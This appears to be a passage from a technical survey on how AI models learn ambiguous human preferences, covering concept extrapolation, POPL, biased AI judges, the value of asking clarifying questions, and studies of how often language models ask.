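Stuart Armstrong's work on "concept extrapolation" starts from the same problem. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of defining death as the heart stopping. This definition worked while a stopped heart always occurred with the other signs of death, but a police system trained on it would now arrest heart transplant surgeons. The system needs to detect that the signs no longer always occur together and generate more than one candidate meaning for the concept.

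The number of candidate readings can be very large. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes pictures with a 0 above another 0, or a 1 above another 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use any curve of either digit, so there are hundreds of possible features. Unlabelled pictures with a 0 above a 1 show that the top and bottom digits can vary separately, while pictures that mix the left and right halves of digits would suggest other features. Similarly, if friendly answers are also always long in the unjudged pairs, the method has no basis for separating friendliness from length.

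In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to the coin game. Their system was given 50 new levels without any rewards and produced two hypotheses about the goal, either to reach the right-hand end or to reach the coin. The researchers then tested four agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

| Agent | Reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
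| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Maximises the average of the two hypotheses | 65.4% |
| Follows the coin hypothesis after a person selects it | 71.7% |

Keeping both hypotheses improved the result even before anyone said which was right. But the algorithm is proprietary, so the result is harder for others to check. The experiment also involved only two obvious hypotheses, so it gives little evidence of how well the system would find the relevant readings of a person's taste in answers.

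### A set of policies for different groups

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues keep a set of reward functions or policies, each meant to suit some group of people, though they don't know who belongs to which group. They treat every recorded preference as a separate test, which a candidate passes if it ranks the two options as the person did. In their theory, if choices contain no noise, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy passes all the same tests and at least one more.

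Their method, Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), finds such candidates by repeated elimination. It shuffles the preferences, removes every candidate that fails the first one, then moves to the next. If all the remaining candidates fail a preference, they all stay. This continues until one candidate is left or the preferences run out, and a new shuffle selects the next member of the set. POPL then makes small random changes to the selected candidates and starts again. A preference that comes early in a shuffle can therefore decide which candidate is selected even if many later ones contradict it, which is how the set keeps candidates that fit minority tastes.

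POPL also preserves noise this way. In the confounded example, the user chooses the short, less accurate answer 12% of the time. Whenever one of those choices comes first in the shuffle, POPL will keep only candidates that rank short, less accurate answers higher, if there are any. About 12% of the selected set would then represent a preference that nobody has. The accuracy and length readings pass the same tests, so which one remains depends only on chance.

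On the data that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels, POPL's average reward scored a harmful answer above a safe one 17.6% of the time, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.1%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Scoring each answer near the bottom of the range given by POPL's set of reward functions lowered the 17.6% to 15.0%, but distributional preference learning did slightly better on both measures with a similar rule. POPL has the advantage of keeping whole reward functions, so a developer can select one for a particular user.

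### When every reading is wrong

A posterior divides probability only among the readings the model considers, so the probability of one reading can approach 1 even if all of them are wrong. Suppose the model considers only the accuracy and length readings, but the user, as in the earlier example, chooses answers by whether they name their sources. In each pair, one answer is longer and the other more accurate. The answer that names its sources is the longer one in 60% of pairs, and the user chooses the sourced answer 88% of the time, so the longer answer wins 58% of the comparisons.

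Each win for the longer answer multiplies the odds in favour of the length reading by 7.4, and each loss divides them by 7.4. The user does not care about length, but these odds tend to grow with more data, and after 400 comparisons they will almost always exceed a million to one.

The mismatch can be detected, because the length reading predicts that the longer answer will win 88% of the time, and it actually wins 58%. But if the model can also adjust the noise scale, it will fit the 58% by treating the user as careless, with a mild preference for long answers. Repeating some comparisons could still reveal the error.

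A wrong noise model causes a similar failure when people differ. Suppose 55% of users prefer long answers, 45% prefer short ones, and each person follows their own preference 88% of the time. If the model assumes that everyone shares one preference and that all other variation is chance, a few thousand pooled choices will bring the probability it assigns to everyone preferring long answers close to 1. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues observed this pattern in Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, which samples reward functions from a posterior. In a simulation with two equal groups, the sampled functions included a good match for only one group, while POPL's set included matches for both. The researchers attribute this failure to the assumption that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

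*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to detect when a robot's model is missing a feature as people physically correct the robot. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup, and someone pushes the arm away from their body, which also lowers it. If the robot's model includes distance from the table but not distance from people, the robot will learn to stay close to the table.

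Their method asks whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change in the features the robot knows about. A person who wanted the arm lower would push straight down, so a mostly sideways push suggests another purpose. The efficiency estimate is

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would change the known features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. With seven dimensions, an actual effort of 10 against a minimum of 9 gives a β of 3.5, while a minimum of 3 gives 0.5. The robot converts β into a probability that the correction concerns a known feature, and learns less from it when that probability is low.

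In a study with 12 people, the method reduced errors when participants corrected a feature missing from the robot's model, and made no significant difference when they corrected a known one. Participants also reported less unintended learning. However, the method does not identify the missing feature. A clumsy push meant to correct a known feature also looks inefficient, so the robot may learn too little from people who have trouble controlling it.

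Choices between answers have no direct equivalent of wasted effort, because clicking on either answer is equally easy. A developer would need other signs that the known features do not explain a choice, such as users' written reasons or stable choices that the model keeps predicting badly.

### What it costs to keep readings open

The extra computation depends on what the developer duplicates. Lee, Williams and colleagues' 100 reward heads added 0.03% to the size of their model. DivDis roughly doubles the computation in each training step, because it processes unlabelled data alongside the labelled data. Training a separate language model for each reading would take far more computation, but a developer can avoid this by using the different rewards to choose among answers from one language model.

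Keeping several readings open can also make a model's behaviour less useful. Suppose accuracy and length are unrelated in a language model's original answers, each has a standard deviation of 1, and the weight on the KL penalty is 1. The table gives the user's average gain from training, after subtracting the penalty.

| Reward used in training | Gain if only accuracy matters | Gain if only length matters |
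|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reading | +2 | −2 |
| Length reading | −2 | +2 |
| Average of the two | +1 | +1 |

Training on the average gives up half of the possible gain, but it is still better than guessing at 50–50 odds, which gives an average gain of zero. A compromise can fail everyone, though. In a simulated maze from the variational preference learning paper, users wanted an agent to go to different places, and training on a pooled reward sent it to the wrong goal.

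Some uncertainty never resolves. In the confounded example, the data don't change the analyst's prior belief about the difference between the two weights, so the developer who chose the prior has in effect chosen the answer. Adding more possible features makes this worse, because ordinary choices will never separate all of them. Most of these ambiguities are harmless, though. When the most accurate answer available is also the longest, it is the best answer under both the accuracy and length readings, so the assistant can give it without knowing which reading is right.

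## When should a model ask, and how should it act meanwhile?

When the most accurate answer available is not the longest one, an assistant needs to know which of the two the user cares about. More comparisons in which accuracy and length rise together will not tell it, but one that sets them against each other will. Suppose the assistant offers a short answer that is one unit more accurate and a long answer that is one unit longer. Under the accuracy reading, the user picks the short answer 88% of the time, and under the length reading, 12% of the time. Picking the short answer therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the accuracy reading by

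0.88 / 0.12 = e² ≈ 7.4.

Starting from even odds, one such reply raises the probability to 88%, and a second consistent reply raises it to 98%. If the two replies conflict, they cancel out and the odds are even again.

These figures assume that the user reads both answers. Someone who clicks at random one time in five will pick the short answer between 10% and 90% of the time, so a single reply cannot shift the odds by more than a factor of 9. The figures also assume only two readings. If a third reading puts a weight of 1 on each feature, and all three start out equally likely, two choices of the short answer raise the probability of the accuracy reading to only 75%.

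A question is informative only if the readings predict different replies. Developers often look instead for comparisons whose outcome is hardest for the model to predict. Before asking, the model in this example gives the short answer a 50% chance of being preferred. But it would also give 50% to either of two equally good answers, and asking about those would be useless because both readings predict 50%.

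Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, makes a similar point with an old fable about a classifier meant to detect tanks. All the photos of tanks were taken on sunny days, so the classifier learned to detect sunshine. If it had asked people to label the images it was most uncertain about, it would have shown them pictures of medium brightness. They would have labelled these "no tank", and the classifier would have learned to count only very sunny pictures as tanks. A picture of a tank on a cloudy day would have exposed the mistake, but the classifier can ask for one only if it detects that more than one concept fits its data.

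### Choosing comparisons with the nuisance in mind

A developer who buys thousands of labels can calculate which comparisons to collect. Suppose people care only about accuracy, while the AI judge that supplies the labels also favours length. The weight on accuracy is the parameter of interest, and the judge's weight on length is the nuisance. A share p of the comparisons differ by one unit in both accuracy and length, and the rest differ by one unit in length alone. If every label is equally informative, the information left about accuracy, after the deduction for the unknown nuisance, is

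p − p² per label.

This is zero at p = 1, where every pair differs in accuracy, and highest at p = ½. The developer should therefore spend half the budget on pairs that don't differ in accuracy. These pairs reveal nothing about accuracy by themselves, but they show how much of the judge's behaviour is due to length. *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (2023) describes this as a dilemma between spending a limited budget on the target and on the nuisance, and finds that neglecting the nuisance can badly bias the estimate of the target.

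*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* turns the idea into a selection method called nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD). NAOD weights each possible error in the reward by how much it would change the trained language model's behaviour, so errors that would not affect the answers are ignored. It also gives every candidate comparison a weight between 0 and 1, and these weights add up to the budget. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm then repeatedly shifts weight towards the batch of comparisons that would reduce the expected loss fastest. Finally, NAOD keeps the comparisons with the largest weights and swaps individual ones as long as that helps.

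The researchers tested NAOD on archived judgements from 17 AI judges, combined with 32 to 512 human labels. Regret measures how far the resulting behaviour falls short of the behaviour implied by a reference reward, which they fitted to a separate set of human choices.

| Comparisons chosen | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Least predictable | 13.42 | 57.10% |
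| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Most informative, ignoring the nuisance | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD had 29% lower regret than the matching design that ignores the nuisance. Choosing the least predictable comparisons was worse than collecting no new labels. However, NAOD predicted human choices hardly any better than random selection did, so the case for it depends on the regret measure.

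NAOD also needs a good description of the judge's bias, which it learns from earlier data. In a simulation with 960 new labels, the design that ignores the nuisance did better when earlier data were scarce. The two designs performed equally well when there were about as many earlier observations as new labels, and NAOD did better when there were twice as many. Because NAOD treats human choices as the target, it can correct for a judge's bias toward padding but not for users being misled by padding themselves.

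### Asking about features

A model can also ask people about individual features. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared kinds of question about mushrooms that varied in six features, such as colour and smell. For an ordinary question, people choose which of two mushrooms they prefer. For a feature question, they choose which mushroom's colour they prefer, then which one's smell, and so on for each feature. The researchers also asked some people to describe in words which features decided their choice.

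The method treats any feature a person leaves out as irrelevant to that choice. It then creates extra training pairs by swapping the omitted features' values between the two mushrooms and keeping the recorded preference. In a study of 36 people, combining choices, feature questions and descriptions produced more accurate reward models than choices alone, especially when only a few features mattered.

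People who made choices and answered feature questions took longer and were more frustrated than people who only made choices. Adding descriptions, which let people concentrate on the features that mattered, removed both differences. But each group had only 12 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in effort. The participants also applied preferences the researchers had assigned, so the results don't show how well people can name the reasons for their own choices.

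A feature question shows which direction someone prefers but not how much they would give up for it. For example, a user may want an answer to be both more accurate and more detailed. Only a choice between a short, accurate answer and a detailed, inaccurate one shows which matters more to them.

Swapping features that the learner's explanation omits can settle that question without anyone asking the learner. Suppose the learner prefers a long accurate answer to a short inaccurate one and explains, "It showed every step." The method would swap the accuracy of the two answers and record that the learner prefers a long inaccurate answer to a short accurate one. If the learner had taken accuracy for granted, this invented comparison would be wrong, and it is the one the developer most needed a person to make.

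### When is a question worth its cost?

A question can be informative and still not worth asking. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a user needs a long answer. Giving that user a short answer causes a loss of 4, while giving a long answer to someone who wanted a short one causes a loss of 1. The expected losses are

long answer: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

short answer: 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.

If the assistant doesn't ask, it should give the long answer, even though the user probably doesn't need it. A question that settles the matter removes the remaining expected loss of 0.7, so it is worth asking if it burdens the user by less than that.

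| Chance that the user needs the long answer | Better answer without asking | Most that a question is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Short | 0.08 |
| 20% | Either | 0.80 |
| 30% | Long | 0.70 |
| 50% | Long | 0.50 |
| 90% | Long | 0.10 |

The assistant is most uncertain about the user at 50%, but a question is most useful at 20%, where the two answers have the same expected loss. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this distinction to an assistant that asks only if the expected benefit of asking, minus a penalty for the messages, exceeds the value of acting immediately. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses the same distinction to grade AI agents on optimisation problems, where a solver can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision.

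A question is worth less when the user's reply is unreliable. If the reply is right 88% of the time, the question is worth about 0.47 instead of 0.7. If the reply is right only 60% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because the assistant should give the long answer whatever the user says. In this example, the reply can change the decision only if it is right more than 63% of the time.

The value also depends on how long the preference lasts. If the assistant can use the same reply for ten similar requests, that reply could be worth up to 7, which would justify a fairly tedious question. If the user wants detail about loans but not about train times, the assistant will have to ask again or risk misapplying the reply.

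Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a rule of this kind on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility when questions carried a high penalty. The hardest part in practice is setting the losses. They cannot be determined from choices alone, so the figures of 4 and 1 have to come from other evidence or from the developer's judgement.

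### Acting before the matter is settled

An assistant can often avoid the question by giving an answer that suits both kinds of user. It could put the monthly payment at the top and the steps underneath. Suppose the loss from this layout is 0.2 for the learner, because the steps are less prominent, and 0.3 for everyone else, because there is more on the screen. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.27, so a question is worth at most 0.27.

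Making mistakes easy to reverse has a similar effect. If a learner who gets the short answer can ask for the steps with a loss of 0.5, the expected loss from answering briefly falls from 1.2 to 0.15, so the short answer becomes the better default and few questions would be worth asking first. This works only if the user notices the mistake. A learner who unknowingly copies down a wrong figure will not ask for a correction. An assistant also cannot take back an email it has sent, so writing a draft is a safer default than sending.

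*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom ask for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous. When they do ask, they have often already acted and want to check that they did the right thing. In the model used by *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an AI agent with a pending question continues with work that does not depend on the reply, and withdraws the question if it finds the information in existing records.

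A more general approach is to choose behaviour that does reasonably well under many possible rewards. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) do this with an ensemble of reward models and a "k-of-N" rule. At each step, the algorithm samples N reward models, picks the k that give the current behaviour the lowest value, and changes the behaviour to raise its average value under those k. When k equals N, this maximises the average over all the reward models, and when k is 1 and N is large, it comes close to optimising for the worst case.

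In one test, an agent earned 1 point for naming a handwritten digit correctly, nothing for a mistake, and always 0.25 for asking for help. After training on digits alone, it saw pictures of clothing. When the 1-of-20 rule chose its behaviour separately for each picture, the agent asked for help with 89% of the clothing, compared with about 2% after ordinary training. It asked for help with fewer than 2% of familiar digits, so it lost few points by being cautious. But when the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained the models on only 1% of the digits, the rule produced no extra caution, because the models had not yet learned that asking for help was a reliable way to earn points.

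The rule depends on disagreement within the ensemble, so it adds no caution if every member has learned the same weights for accuracy and length. The algorithm also requires exact calculations over a list of possible states, so it would need approximations before it could guide a language model.

Worst-case caution can give unlikely readings too much weight. Suppose only 2% of users need the long answer. The short answer then has an expected loss of 0.08, and the long answer 0.98. About a third of the time, a sample of 20 rewards will include at least one from a user who needs the long answer. Under the 1-of-20 rule, which counts only the worst reward in the sample, the short answer has an average loss of 1.3 and the long answer a loss of 1, so the assistant would give everyone the long answer. Averaging the 10 worst rewards out of 20 lowers the short answer's loss to 0.16, and the assistant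 would choose the short answer instead. Mohammedalamen and colleagues leave k and N to the developer, who in effect decides how much a rare need should count. Extreme caution makes sense if the rare user has a severe allergy, but not if they would just have liked more detail.

### Do models ask, and does it help?

Language models have tended to ask few clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on a set of questions that included 575 ambiguous ones, such as who played Annie, a role with several film versions. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but none asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time when they simply had to answer. The recognition rates partly reflect a tendency to call questions ambiguous, since most models did worse at identifying the clear ones. The models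 were also old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5.

Newer agents still ask rarely, and often about the wrong thing. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users of different ages and backgrounds gave web tasks to nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents could ask up to five questions per task, but asked only 609 in 3,330 runs. Only 24% of those questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question did not help. Its task completion rate on the users' reworded requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%. In most cases where rewording a request lowered the score, the agent had acted on what the user said but still got it wrong, and more questions would not necessarily fix that.

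Training can change how often models ask. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. A model that always asked would score 100% on that measure, so the more useful result is that the agent correctly judged whether to ask for 84% of vague and clear instructions combined.

Su and Cardie suggest that training on human ratings discourages questions, because annotators reward answers that look useful. They did not test this, but it is plausible, since an annotator comparing a finished answer with a question sees only the answer's benefit. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) argues that ordinary preference labels penalise answers that backtrack, even when the final answer is correct, but backtracking is only analogous to asking a question. A direct test would compare how often the same model asks before and after preference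 training.

Users seem to like being asked, but they then check the answer less. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before answering and followed their replies. Two in every three answers broke a requirement stated in the task.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
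|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Few participants found the questions a burden, and those who answered them went on to ask for fewer changes based on personal taste. But they were more likely to miss mistakes in the parts of the decision they had been asked about, accepting 60% of answers with a mistake there and 43% of answers with a mistake elsewhere. For example, someone who said they would install the lock themselves might get a suitable lock that arrived after the deadline.

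The answers in the group with questions were also more personal, so we can't tell from the study whether the conversation or the better fit made people less careful. Either way, the effect should be included in the expected loss from asking. If one answer in ten contains an error with a loss of 5, accepting 13 percentage points more of these errors adds about 0.07 to the expected loss. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants run extra checks on the parts of an answer that the assistants asked about.

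### When the question shapes the reply

The wording of a question can also influence the preference it is meant to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues cite sixty years of research in which people formed preferences on the spot from cues in the question. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used this effect deliberately. They had people compare stretches of behaviour in a simple task, and changed only the question to encourage them to judge either the points earned or the quality of the decisions. The new wording shifted people's choices in some settings but not in others. The researchers see this as a way to collect cleaner data, and it can be if the developer knows which standard people should apply, but it is a source of error when the developer is trying to find out what someone values.

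A leading question may be worth very little. Suppose the assistant asks, "Would you like me to show every step?" and 95% of users who need the steps say yes, but so do 70% of those who don't. A yes raises the chance that the user needs the long answer only from 30% to 37%. A no is more informative, lowering it to 7%, but is rarer. The question is therefore worth 0.15 instead of 0.7. Showing the user two real answers avoids encouraging a yes in this way, though the choice of examples can still influence the reply.

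Asking can also create new demands. When Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask a question about action tasks that were already fully specified, the completion rate fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated users replied with new constraints. Real users may invent fewer constraints, but they may still feel obliged to state a preference they don't have. An assistant can reduce this pressure by offering "no preference" as a reply. If a user's reply changes with the wording of the question, the assistant can fall back on the answer with the result first and the steps below.
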